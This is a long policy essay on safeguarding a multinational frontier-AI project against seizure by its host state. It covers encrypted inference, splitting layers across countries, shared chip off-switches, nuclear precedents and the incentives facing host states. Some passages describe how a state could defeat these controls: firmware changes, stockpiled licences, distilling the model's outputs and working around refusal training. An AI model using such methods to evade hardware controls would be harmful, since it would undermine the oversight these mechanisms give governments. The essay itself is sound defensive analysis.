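The best recent times are for Llama-3-8B, another small model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 chip, 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, and 21.6 seconds on eight of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation chips. Without encryption, a single H100 would take something like 5 to 10 milliseconds, so encryption makes it about 10,000 to 20,000 times slower.

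Accuracy is not the main obstacle to running models under encryption. In *Cerium* (2025), an encrypted version of BERT scored 69.3% on a language test, the same as the ordinary version. Speed is also improving quickly. You et al. ran encrypted BERT in 24.6 seconds on an A100 chip, compared with the 602 seconds reported in 2025 for an earlier system, THOR. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) published what they believe is the first open-source system that runs all of Llama-3-8B under encryption on graphics chips, in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*.

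A frontier model might have a trillion weights, 125 times as many as Llama-3-8B. If the time grew in proportion, and the model used all its weights for every token, eight H100s would need about 53 minutes just to read the 128-token prompt. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce the time, but the host could learn something from seeing which weights they used.

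These systems also protect the customer's prompt from the company running the model, rather than protecting the weights. You and colleagues leave the weights readable. *MOAI* (2026) likewise multiplies readable weights by encrypted inputs, and averages 2.36 minutes per input for BERT on a graphics chip. A state that seized a server running either system would get the weights immediately. Encrypting the weights too would hide them, but would require more memory and slower multiplications. If each custodian held part of the decryption key, they would also have to cooperate on every token.

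A newer worry is that Anthropic's quantum algorithm may matter more for homomorphic encryption than for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. Homomorphic encryption relies on lattices, and the structured component used by You and colleagues has size 65,536, far larger than in either standard.

Neither homomorphic encryption nor multi-party computation can run a frontier model at a useful speed today. If homomorphic encryption became fast enough and covered the weights, an occupier could not read the model or its answers unless the encryption was broken or the keyholders helped.

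### Different layers in different states

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The project could put the first few layers in Canada, the next few in Britain and so on, so that no country had them all. The model writes one token at a time, and every token needs a complete trip through the stack. The last country must then send the new token back to the first before work on the next one can begin. The added delay is

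delay per token = border crossings × delay per crossing

With nine countries there are nine crossings. At 100 milliseconds each, they add 0.9 seconds per token. The table shows the total delay for a short answer and for a long stretch of reasoning, excluding computation time.

| Countries | Delay per token | Answer of 500 tokens | Reasoning of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 33 minutes |
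| 3 | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 9 | 0.9 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |

Delays would be much shorter between neighbouring countries. A message between the Netherlands and Germany takes closer to 10 milliseconds, so a ring of three nearby countries might add only 30 milliseconds per token. A small model can also predict several tokens ahead, which the large one can then check in a single trip. While the chips wait, they can process other people's requests, so the project could serve many users at once, though each would wait longer for an answer. Petals, a system that divides models among volunteers' computers, has reached about six tokens a second with a model of 70 billion weights.

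An occupier in one of the nine countries would get a ninth of the layers, which can't produce answers on their own. It could also shut the model down for everyone by switching those layers off. The project could guard against a shutdown by keeping each part in two countries, but if each of the nine then held two parts, five of them could assemble the whole model. If MacAskill's coalition distributed the layers in proportion to each member's compute, the United States would hold half the model and would need to rebuild or steal only the other half.

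Today's technology could run a frontier model this way, though more slowly. A single host that occupied its own site would not have the full weights until it acquired or retrained the missing layers. The arrangement would not help if a complete copy remained from training the model in one place.

### Parts that stop fitting together

Spies could also collect the missing parts one at a time. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at the start-up Pluralis propose a defence that keeps changing the parts while the model as a whole stays the same.

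Suppose one country multiplies a number by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, for a combined factor of 30. If the first country then doubles its weight to 12 and the second halves its own to 2.5, the combined factor is still 30. But a spy who copied the 6 before the change and the 2.5 after it would get 15. The real method does this with large random matrices and their inverses at every boundary between participants, then deletes the matrices. This is much like refreshing the shares of a divided key.

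Long and colleagues changed the parts of two small models 10,000 times and found almost no effect on the models' output. Making a change every 30 seconds would slow a running model by about 3% and require 10% more memory. To simulate a theft, they combined parts from different times. Retraining the mismatched model until it worked took at least 60% of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

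That would be a modest delay for a state with many chips. If the state would otherwise need six months to repeat the training run, it would need about 3.6 months with the stolen parts. The result also falls short of the original goal. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which introduced the idea, requires that nobody be able to extract a usable model with less computation than it would take to train one from scratch.

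The evidence comes from simulations on a single machine, using models with roughly half a billion and one billion weights. The design also depends on most participants being honest and on any attacker having only a small fraction of the project's computing power. Those conditions might hold for thousands of volunteers, but not for a coalition in which one government hosts half the chips. The method is worth testing on larger models but is not ready for a frontier model.

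### Using the model without having it

A state may want to use the model rather than obtain its weights. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes and did not ask for a copy of it. A state that occupied a data centre could leave the protected servers running, take over the staff's accounts and order the model to write malware or help design its successor. Attestation would keep succeeding, because the servers would still be running the software that the custodians had approved.

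The state could also distil the model by saving its answers. If each server produced 10,000 tokens a second, a thousand servers would produce 864 billion in a day. That is not far below the 1.1 trillion tokens the Templar project used to train Covenant-72B, although the answers would be narrower data than a normal training set. Long and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which researchers recovered one layer of a commercial language model just by sending it queries.

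The project could write limits into the approved software so that the servers accept only requests signed by authorised users, cap the number of answers, or stop when permission from other states expires. An occupier could not remove these limits without changing the software's fingerprint, as long as the hardware protection held. But a request that an authorised user signed under threat would look the same as one signed willingly. Training the model to refuse dangerous tasks would help somewhat, until the state's engineers found a way around that training.

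Dividing the computation among countries gives them more control over compelled use than confidential computing at a single site does. If three countries each run a third of the layers, the other two can stop the model, even mid-answer, as soon as they hear that soldiers have entered the first site. With confidential computing at a single site, the other countries release the key once and take no part in producing the answers, so they would need a separate way to stop the machines from abroad.

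## Off-switches shared among states

A shared off-switch lets a set number of states stop a data centre in another state. Bostrom sketches one that would help foreign countries resist if the American government tried to take over an AGI company. Each of M countries holds a secret signing key and regularly sends a signed message to the company's American data centres. The machines keep running as long as valid messages arrive from at least N countries. If fewer than N countries send them, the machines stop until the countries are satisfied that the American government is respecting their contractual rights.

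The machines shut down if the countries stop sending their approval. Engineers call this a *dead man's switch*, after the handle a train driver must hold to keep the brakes off. Soldiers occupying a data centre could cut its cables to block a shutdown order, but they couldn't forge Japan's approval to keep it running.

### How many refusals should stop the machines

Bostrom gives the example of a switch that no country could use alone but any two-thirds of the countries could use together. To find the right N, suppose that h refusals should be just enough to stop the machines. If h countries refuse, M − h messages still arrive, and this has to be fewer than N. If only h − 1 refuse, M − h + 1 messages arrive, and this has to be at least N. Only one whole number meets both conditions:

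N = M − h + 1

With nine countries and six refusals, N = 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

If the nine countries were the founders in MacAskill's plan, the United States would have a key and could always send its own message, so it would need messages from only three other founders to keep a seized data centre running. Taking away its key would not help much, because stopping the machines would take refusals from six of the remaining eight countries, and the United States would still need only three messages. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could supply four. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could not stop the machines even if all four refused.

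The table shows other settings, with the same illustrative probabilities as for the divided decryption key. Each of the other founders has a 0.2 chance of giving in to the United States, and each of the nine has a 0.1 chance of accidentally missing a message.

| Refusals that stop the machines | Messages needed (N) | Foreign messages the US needs | US keeps the machines running | Accidental stop |
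|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.0003% | 61% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0.01% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 20.3% | 0.006% |

On these odds, the two-thirds setting works well for avoiding accidents but poorly for resisting a seizure. Founders who mainly feared the host would do better to let four refusals stop the machines, although the 1.0% would again rise to 11.8% if the Five Eyes acted as a bloc.

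### If one state can use the switch alone

Forethought's proposal gives the leaders of all the founding members access to the off-switches but does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, an American government planning a seizure would have to win over all eight other founders or disable the switches. But New Zealand could halt the project over an unrelated trade dispute, and an outside enemy could halt it by hacking or frightening only one government.

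The American president would also have access to the off-switches. Half the project's computing power would be abroad, so a president who had disabled the switches at the American sites could then shut down the foreign sites, leaving the United States with the only working half. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a similar danger, in which a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to approve updates for everyone else's.

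They also suggest the opposite extreme, in which a chip needs permission from only one of several major states and would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect chip owners from a hostile government, but it would be useless against a host that was one of those states, because the host could keep approving its own machines.

### Putting the switch inside the chip

The simplest off-switch would be a server that checks the messages and controls the data centre's power supply, but the host's engineers could bypass it as soon as they were inside the building. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each AI chip.

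Each block performs a simple task the chip needs, such as addition or sending data in the right direction, but only while it has an allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip is turned on and falls with every operation. To get more, the block generates a random number and sends it out, and the keyholders return a signed licence for that number. The block then checks the signature and adds to its allowance. If enough blocks run out, the chip's calculations go wrong.

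An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts of the chip around them. Petrie's main design also keeps no secret on the chip, so an attacker could not extract one the way researchers extracted a signing key in the TEE.fail attack. He estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion, such as Nvidia's H100.

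Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a secret group with perhaps a billion dollars from unlocking chips in bulk. He treats a government that openly holds the chips and tries to unlock them as a more ambitious test. An AI project's chips would face that test if its host state seized the project, and nobody has yet shown that a chip of this kind would pass.

### Ways around the switch

The host could move the model to chips without a switch, unless the weights were encrypted and the host had no access to the keys. Even with those protections, it could train a replacement model on those chips.

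It could also change the *firmware*, the built-in software that runs a chip. Petrie has proposed a firmware version of his off-switch because it would be the fastest to introduce. But if Nvidia alone approved firmware updates, the American government could order the company to issue one that ignored the foreign messages.

A third method is to save up permissions before the seizure. The random numbers in Petrie's design stop a host from collecting licences for later use, since each licence is issued for a number that the block has just generated. The host might still build up a large allowance by requesting more licences than it needed, so the designers would have to cap the allowance. The allowance also disappears when the chip loses power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences that permit a fixed number of operations. A host could make such a licence last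 longer by using the chips only for its most important work.

Cutting the network would not help the host, because the machines would stop when their licences ran out. But a storm or a damaged undersea cable that cut the network would stop them too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. If licences lasted a week and the countries renewed them daily, the host would have six or seven days of use left after a seizure. At the 864 billion tokens a day in the earlier example, it could save five or six trillion tokens of the model's answers and use them to train a copy.

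Someone who stole enough signing keys could keep the machines running, and someone who destroyed enough of them could disable the chips even if no country wanted them stopped. The damage would be permanent because Petrie would build the matching public keys into the circuits, so each country would need backups of its signing key in several places. Fixed public keys would also make it hard to remove a country that left the coalition. The countries could avoid this by holding shares of a single signing key and refreshing the shares when the membership changed.

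### Who would approve the updates

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device, a sealed enclosure that would hold an AI chip and a second processor to check everything going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could also destroy the chip. The second processor could block a large training run until several states approved it. It could also encrypt the weights before they left the device, so that only other approved devices could read them. This would make it harder for a host to move the model to ordinary chips.

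The processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if no update arrived. Whoever approved the updates would control the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every member of a small group of major states or blocs should have to sign any change to the rules. The American government could not then remove a restriction by ordering Nvidia to do it, but it could veto any new restriction.

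If the group could not agree on an update, all the chips would stop. To prevent one state from using this as a threat, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version. But with only three approvers, two could still refuse and make demands of the third. If one approver could grant an extension alone, it might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly keep its own data centres on the old ones. The signing devices could number every approval to prevent a state from issuing two that conflict, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

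The keyholders would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each make a processor for the chip, which would lock down if the two gave different results. Inspectors could take apart one finished device in a thousand. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 10,000 sabotaged devices, the chance would be above 99.99%. They would still have to recognise the sabotage. A host would need to sabotage thousands of chips to defeat an off-switch, so sampling is more useful here than against a thief who needs only one faulty device to extract a model.

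None of this is close to general use. Petrie and colleagues expect that adequate physical security and verification methods could take several years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, calls enforcement built into chips "largely theoretical". Manufacturers would then have to build the new chips, and data centres would have to replace the old ones. A project founded in 2027 would probably have to start with a firmware switch or a guarded power switch, both of which a host could defeat more easily.

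### Nuclear weapons on another state's soil

Governments have more experience dividing control over nuclear weapons. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American-built Thor missiles. British crews operated them and Americans maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. A launch required two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American who controlled arming the warhead. In Bostrom's terms, M and N were both 2, so either country could block a launch.

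The two governments had also agreed in 1958 on how they would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, as *A matter of joint decision* describes. Britain had no second key for the American bombers, so it had to rely on this promise. Thor is good evidence that allies can operate a shared switch, but only weak evidence that the switch would survive a seizure, because both keys were on British soil and British troops could have overpowered the American officers. The Thor system lasted partly because neither government wanted to betray the other.

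The United States later relied less on guards. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called *permissive action links*, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, including those that allied forces would use in a war. The host country could have the weapon on its territory and the aircraft to carry it, but the United States kept the code. After the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. Independent analysts believed that around 50 American nuclear bombs were there. Nobody is known to have tried to take them, so the episode did not test the locks, but it showed how quickly conditions at a foreign base can change.

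### Ukraine after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had more than 4,500 nuclear weapons on its territory, but the launch codes for the long-range missiles were in Moscow. *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) discusses a history of the period by Mariana Budjeryn. She writes that President Leonid Kravchuk asked Ukrainian specialists for a "blocking button" to veto a Russian launch, but that it proved infeasible. His veto depended on whether the general commanding the missile forces in Ukraine would consult him. Ukrainian officials, however, told American diplomats at the time that a launch also needed Kravchuk's order.

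Countries that try to add an off-switch to a foreign data centre after a dispute begins could face the same difficulty as Kravchuk. They would need the host's help to install it, and until then they might depend on one engineer at the site to disobey orders.

Estimates differ on how long the Russian codes would have kept Ukraine from using the weapons. Senior Russian officers estimated that Ukraine would need six months to a year to break them, according to Time magazine. Unnamed Western analysts cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* thought Ukraine could gain full operational control in 12 to 18 months. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center states that Ukraine could have developed what it lacked "in a relatively short time".

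King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* takes the opposite view, that Ukraine couldn't have launched the missiles or used the warheads because Moscow had the codes and Ukraine lacked the expertise. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Budjeryn takes a middle position, that Ukraine had inherited many weapons and built many of the missiles itself, but had neither operational control nor the industry to make its own nuclear fuel.

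The dispute is partly about what counts as control. Ukraine might have broken the codes on some bombs and cruise missiles within a year but been unable to maintain an arsenal for twenty years. The Russian officers also had a reason to exaggerate the danger, and nobody tested the estimates. The locks may not have covered every weapon. Sinovets cites a Russian general's statement that his country's nuclear forces were not fully equipped with coded locks until 1993, by which time the short-range weapons had left Ukraine.

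If the published estimates are roughly right, the codes gave Russia and the United States between six and eighteen months. They used the time to negotiate, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Ukraine received reactor fuel, American money for dismantling the missiles, and security assurances that Russia later broke. A host with a data centre it could not use might bargain in the same way. It could also look for other AI chips, which the United States could find far more easily than Ukraine could have found other warheads.

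### Blackmail, pre-emption and false alarms

Countries with an off-switch could use it for blackmail, perhaps demanding cheaper access to the model or a trade concession. Requiring more refusals makes this harder, since six governments would have to agree on what to demand. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a little of this leverage, because countries without a leading AI company could use it to insist on greater safety or a fairer share of the benefits. A switch that could be used only after a broken promise would need someone to judge whether a promise had been broken, and Bostrom's scheme leaves that to each keyholder.

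The switch could also push both sides to act early. A host that expected a shutdown might seize the chips while their licences were still valid. Keyholders who saw the host stockpiling ordinary chips might stop the machines before the switch became useless. Aarne and Petrie discuss an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing, and compare it to a less destructive version of an existing proposal, under which states deter a rush to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. The best reply to the worry about pre-emption is that rivals who could turn off a data centre for a week would have less reason to bomb it.

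An off-switch also gives hackers a new target. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, raised this objection in August 2025 and argued against putting kill switches in chips at all. Requiring several signatures would help, but a flaw in the chip circuits that check them could let an attacker bypass the requirement.

By the time a dispute arose, hospitals, banks and armies might depend on the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre would also stop any important work there unrelated to AI, and recommends keeping that work separate from the AI work. The founders could also use separate chips for research and for serving customers. With nine countries, the research chips might need messages from six to keep running, and the service chips from only four. Four refusals would stop the training of new models,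 but it would take six to cut customers off from the existing one.

Aarne and Petrie suggest another graduated limit. A chip whose permission had expired could fall back to a *baseline ruleset*, which would still allow small computations and perhaps the use of models the approvers had already judged safe. They expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions. The fallback would also protect less against a host that had seized the project to use its newest model, unless the founders left that model off the list of approved models.

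A delay before shutdown would give everyone time to correct a mistake. The machines might send a warning when too few messages arrived, slow down after a day and stop after three. But a hostile host would get three more days of answers from the model, or the model itself if the host could read the weights.

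## Whether host states would accept these limits

A government deciding whether to accept a structural hedge would compare the hedged project with its own best alternative. The United States already has leading AI companies under its own law, whereas Portugal's alternative may be to have no frontier AI company. The same treaty could therefore require a heavy sacrifice from the United States but benefit Portugal.

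The host state gets investment in buildings, power lines and chips, and may also get early access to the model and votes on how the project runs. Bostrom hopes for a less obvious gain, that rival states will be less inclined to race or sabotage. This would require rivals to be able to verify the hedge and to expect it to hold in a crisis.

In return, the host gives up powers that it might badly want later, such as searching the site, commandeering the machines in a war or changing the rules after an election. The host loses little by giving up these powers before anything is built, but much more once the project has a valuable model.

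### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a host's promises to a foreign investor weaken after the investor has built something. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how this "obsolescing bargain" works. Before a company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't take the mine away. If the profits are larger than expected and go abroad, the deal looks worse to the host each year. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business, and the government needs the foreigners less. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine.

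Chile nationalised its large copper mines in 1971. The American mining company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside Chile and got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies inside Chile and got nothing at the time, though a later military government agreed to pay it.

The theory works less well for factories, especially in high technology. Their owners have smaller investments to lose and knowledge that is hard to copy, and they can keep the host interested by promising newer products. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. Many business scholars therefore consider the theory out of date, but Eden and colleagues think it still describes one possible outcome of a continuing negotiation.

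An AI data centre is as hard to move as a mine, but its chips lose value within a few years. The company has to keep buying new ones and can threaten to install them elsewhere. That threat gives it more bargaining power than a mining company has, as long as the host wants the next generation of chips.

### When the model improves every month

A growing asset is more tempting to seize, but a host that seizes it may stop the growth. Suppose that a host is entitled to a fifth of the project's value. If it seizes the project, it gets all of the value but improves the model more slowly than the project would have done. The time until the honest fifth is worth more than the whole of the seized project is

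months = ln(1 ÷ share) ÷ ln((1 + project's monthly growth) ÷ (1 + host's monthly growth))

The table compares a host that can't improve the model at all with one that can improve it four-fifths as fast as the project.

| Project's monthly growth | Host can't improve the model | Host improves it at four-fifths of the project's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 months | 14 years |
| 10% | 17 months | 7.3 years |
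| 20% | 9 months | 4 years |

The growth rates are only illustrative, and the formula ignores what the host earns in the meantime. Still, the formula suggests that fast growth weakens the obsolescing bargain if the host depends on foreign researchers and suppliers for the next model. A host that already has the researchers loses little by seizing the project, and the United States is much closer to this position than Luxembourg is. Few politicians, moreover, would wait seven years for a promised benefit.

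Even a patient host may only be postponing the seizure. It could collect its one-fifth share while the model improves, then take everything when progress slows or when the model can do its own research. By then the researchers would have lost much of their bargaining power, and the model would be at its most valuable.

### Seizing the project before the hedge is complete

Hedges take time to build, and the host government can usually see them being built. Creating and dividing a key might take weeks, foreign data centres take years, and chips with built-in off-switches may take even longer. A government that expects a hedge to remove the option of seizure has a reason to seize the project before the hedge is finished.

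Suppose the finished arrangement would be worth 30 units to the host. If the host seizes the project today, it has a 50% chance of gaining 100, and it loses 10 through sanctions and reduced trust whether or not the seizure succeeds. The expected gain is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so the host does better by seizing the project now. If the project had started its hedge when a successful seizure would have gained only 40, the expected gain would have been 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10, and the host would have preferred the arrangement.

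Founders might be able to avoid a confrontation with an inattentive government by building the hedge in small steps, none of them worth a crisis. But a government that looks ahead will compare seizing the project today with facing the finished hedge, however small the next step is. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described a similar cause of war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later and can't trust its rival's promises about how the rival will behave then.

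Building the hedge in secret is probably worse. Sending weights abroad without permission could break export law, and a government that discovered the plan could present seizing the project as a response to a crime. The Manus case also suggests that a government may act even after a company has moved abroad.

The safest time to build these hedges is before the project has much worth taking. Founders who start later can shorten the dangerous period by preparing the foreign sites first, then encrypting the weights and deleting the unencrypted copies on a single day. The governments involved would still have to agree on who gives up power first, a question that also divided the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan in 1946.

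### A superpower that already has the companies

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes mainly to make the plan feasible. Forethought reasons that the country is already dominant, especially in AI, and would probably dominate AGI even without the project. Placing half the compute in the United States is another inducement.

MacAskill lists several more benefits for the United States. Other members would share the cost. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if the United States were not the only country to gain, and some of the best American researchers might prefer an international project to a purely national one and accept the international project's strict security rules. The project would get priority access to advanced chips, and it could persuade chipmakers to expand. MacAskill also counts the checks on any single actor's power as a benefit to the United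 States itself.

He then turns to threats other countries could make. Countries in the chip industry could refuse to supply the United States, or offer to supply China. Other governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI or start their own project. They could also buy as many chips as possible and agree to use them only in a shared project. Some could even threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war.

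MacAskill concedes that many of these threats look unlikely now, but he expects governments to behave differently if they think whoever builds AGI first could leave them powerless. He also thinks the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what the project does.

The plan's appeal depends on what American leaders expect from AI. Forethought distinguishes leaders who think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet from those who see a real chance of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own development enormously. The first group would care more about sharing costs, while the second would pay far more to win.

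A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose that the project costs $1 trillion, Forethought's estimate for the largest training run by the end of the decade. The United States has a 60% chance of success alone and a 90% chance with partners, in which case it pays 52% of the cost and receives 52% of the value, V. In trillions of dollars, its expected gains are

alone: 0.6V − 1

with partners: 0.52 × (0.9V − 1) = 0.468V − 0.52

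The partnership is better for the United States only if AGI is worth less than about $3.6 trillion. An American government that expected AGI to be worth $100 trillion would go alone, because the money saved by the partnership would hardly matter. If chip embargoes and other threats cut its chance of succeeding alone from 60% to 45%, the partnership would be better whatever AGI was worth. The American majority on ordinary decisions also makes the partnership more attractive than a 52% share suggests, but the calculation leaves this out.

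MacAskill thinks that the project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they probably won't expect one. That expectation would also make other countries' threats more serious and the United States more tempted to break the agreement later.

### A majority that cannot open the safe

Despite its majority, the United States could not decrypt the weights alone under the six-of-nine rule. It might accept this for a commercial product, but would find it much harder to accept for a system its armed forces relied on, since four foreign governments could keep the model locked during a war.

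American negotiators would probably object even more to letting six other founders decrypt a copy without American help. No major decision could pass without American votes, so the United States could legally veto deployment, but it would have no technical way to enforce that veto abroad.

The founders could fix this with a two-part key. The United States would hold one part, and the other eight founders would split the second so that any five of them could reconstruct it. Decrypting the model would then require the United States and at least five other founders. But the United States could block decryption by withholding its part. To get American consent, the other founders would therefore give up their best fallback, which is restarting the project from their own copy after an American seizure.

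A government might also sign because it expected to get around the rule. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note would make this easier, because it omits both the divided key and the off-switches. The draft's list of major decisions does not include choosing the contractor that builds the key system, so the American majority might be able to make that choice alone. A treaty meant to restrain the largest member should require both devices and make any change to them a major decision.

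### How the United States shared Intelsat

The history of Intelsat gives some reason to think that the United States would share control. In the early 1960s, it had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone. According to Forethought's history, it chose an international network without much foreign pressure, largely because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their soil.

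The 1964 agreement based votes on estimated use, measured by telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, so calls to and from places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. Forethought gives the opening American share as 60.1% and the guaranteed minimum as 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%. Other histories put the opening share at 61%, which would give a minimum of 50.6%.

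For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5% of the votes beyond its own. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the United States needed only 8.5% beyond its own votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

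Other countries accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. The United States had promised to negotiate a permanent one, which it expected to be less favourable to itself. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. It also required COMSAT, the American company that ran the network, to hand over management by 1979.

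By the time the United States kept its promise, it already had most of what it wanted, because Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969. Armed forces had their own satellites, so sharing a civilian network did not mean sharing control of military communications, whereas an AGI model could do both civilian and military work. No Intelsat partner held a key that could leave the United States without a working system.

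MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, and members would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. A country with AGI might need its partners much less than the United States needed foreign ground stations, so it might refuse to give up votes when the treaty is replaced. The other founders should therefore put the protections they care about most into the first agreement.

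### A middle power that wants a company

A country without a leading AI company gives up less by accepting these limits, because most of the powers it signs away concern a project it would not otherwise have. It may also have more to offer than its size suggests. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, cites such countries' capital, markets, talent, diplomatic influence and roles in the chip supply chain. It argues that a country without reliable access to frontier AI may eventually be unable to run a relevant economy or defend itself.

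European governments are already paying to attract compute. In July 2026 the European Union offered up to €10 billion of public money for seven very large AI data centres and expected at least €20 billion from private investors, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). France promised, alongside the EU, to order €100 million of computing capacity from the site chosen in France, Agence Europe reports. By Vernon's reasoning, a host offers its best terms at this stage, so a project that wanted immunities should ask for them then.

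On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, according to *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the Élysée, the French president's office. They plan a non-profit research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the laboratory as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

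Libnanews reports that the first phase should bring together more than €1 billion in resources. Private partners would provide €800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group. The laboratory would study models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science.

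The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of AI-chip time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running constantly. The EU's tender for its new data centres requires at least 100,000 processors after expansion, so the laboratory would be modest by comparison. The time would come from existing public machines, but the governments have not said which sites would provide it or how much each country would contribute.

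The states would form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which the OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) describes as an instrument for setting up multi-country projects faster. The EDIC would pool the computing time and own shares in the laboratory, a non-profit European company that would hire the researchers and choose the projects.

Libnanews describes this structure in some detail but does not mention immunity for the laboratory's premises, data or staff. An EDIC usually brings little immunity. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2414* (2025) set up one for public administration, with its seat in Athens. The consortium can own property, make contracts and go to court in every member state. Greece recognised it as an international body for value-added tax and excise duty, so it can buy some goods without paying those taxes. The main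 terms of its statutes, published with the decision, contain no rule against searching its offices or taking its property.

France made a similar tax declaration for another consortium, according to a separate European Commission decision. Even if the new EDIC got wider immunities, they might not cover the laboratory, which would be a separate company.

The seven states may not see one another as the threat. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said at the launch summit that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year (HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*). Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, wants breakthroughs to be made in Europe as well as used there (Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*). Both worry about depending on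 outsiders, and immunity from the French police would not reduce that dependence.

EU law gives the members some protection from each other. A government that seized the laboratory's property could face a case in the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings bind it. But the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so a host could argue that security justified the seizure, much as it could under the security reservation in CERN's agreement.

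The project could still add stronger terms before the laboratory begins work, which the organisers expect in the second quarter of 2027. It does not yet have a valuable model for states to fight over. The founders say they favour open science but have not set the licences for results or model weights. A host would gain very little by seizing a laboratory that published its weights, so the lack of immunity would matter much more if the laboratory kept an important model private.

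### A small neutral state

A small host state has less to gain than a superpower from seizing the project, because most of the chips, researchers and customers would be in other countries. Switzerland also earns money and influence from its reputation as a safe home for international organisations, and a single seizure could damage that reputation with all of them. This makes a Swiss promise not to seize the project easier to believe. The Swiss government could still be tempted by a model that would suddenly make the country a great power, but it would have few chips to run the model on, and powerful governments would demand it back.

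A large project would also strain a small country. A 500-megawatt campus running constantly would use about 8% as much electricity as Switzerland does now. It might also become a target, as Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did. Swiss politicians could reasonably ask why their citizens should face higher electricity bills and the risk of an attack for a project that other countries control.

A small neutral state is also less able to resist outside pressure. The United States could threaten its banks or cut off its chip supply until it admitted American inspectors. A founder might therefore place an encrypted spare copy and a few custodians there, and put the main campus in a state better able to defend it.

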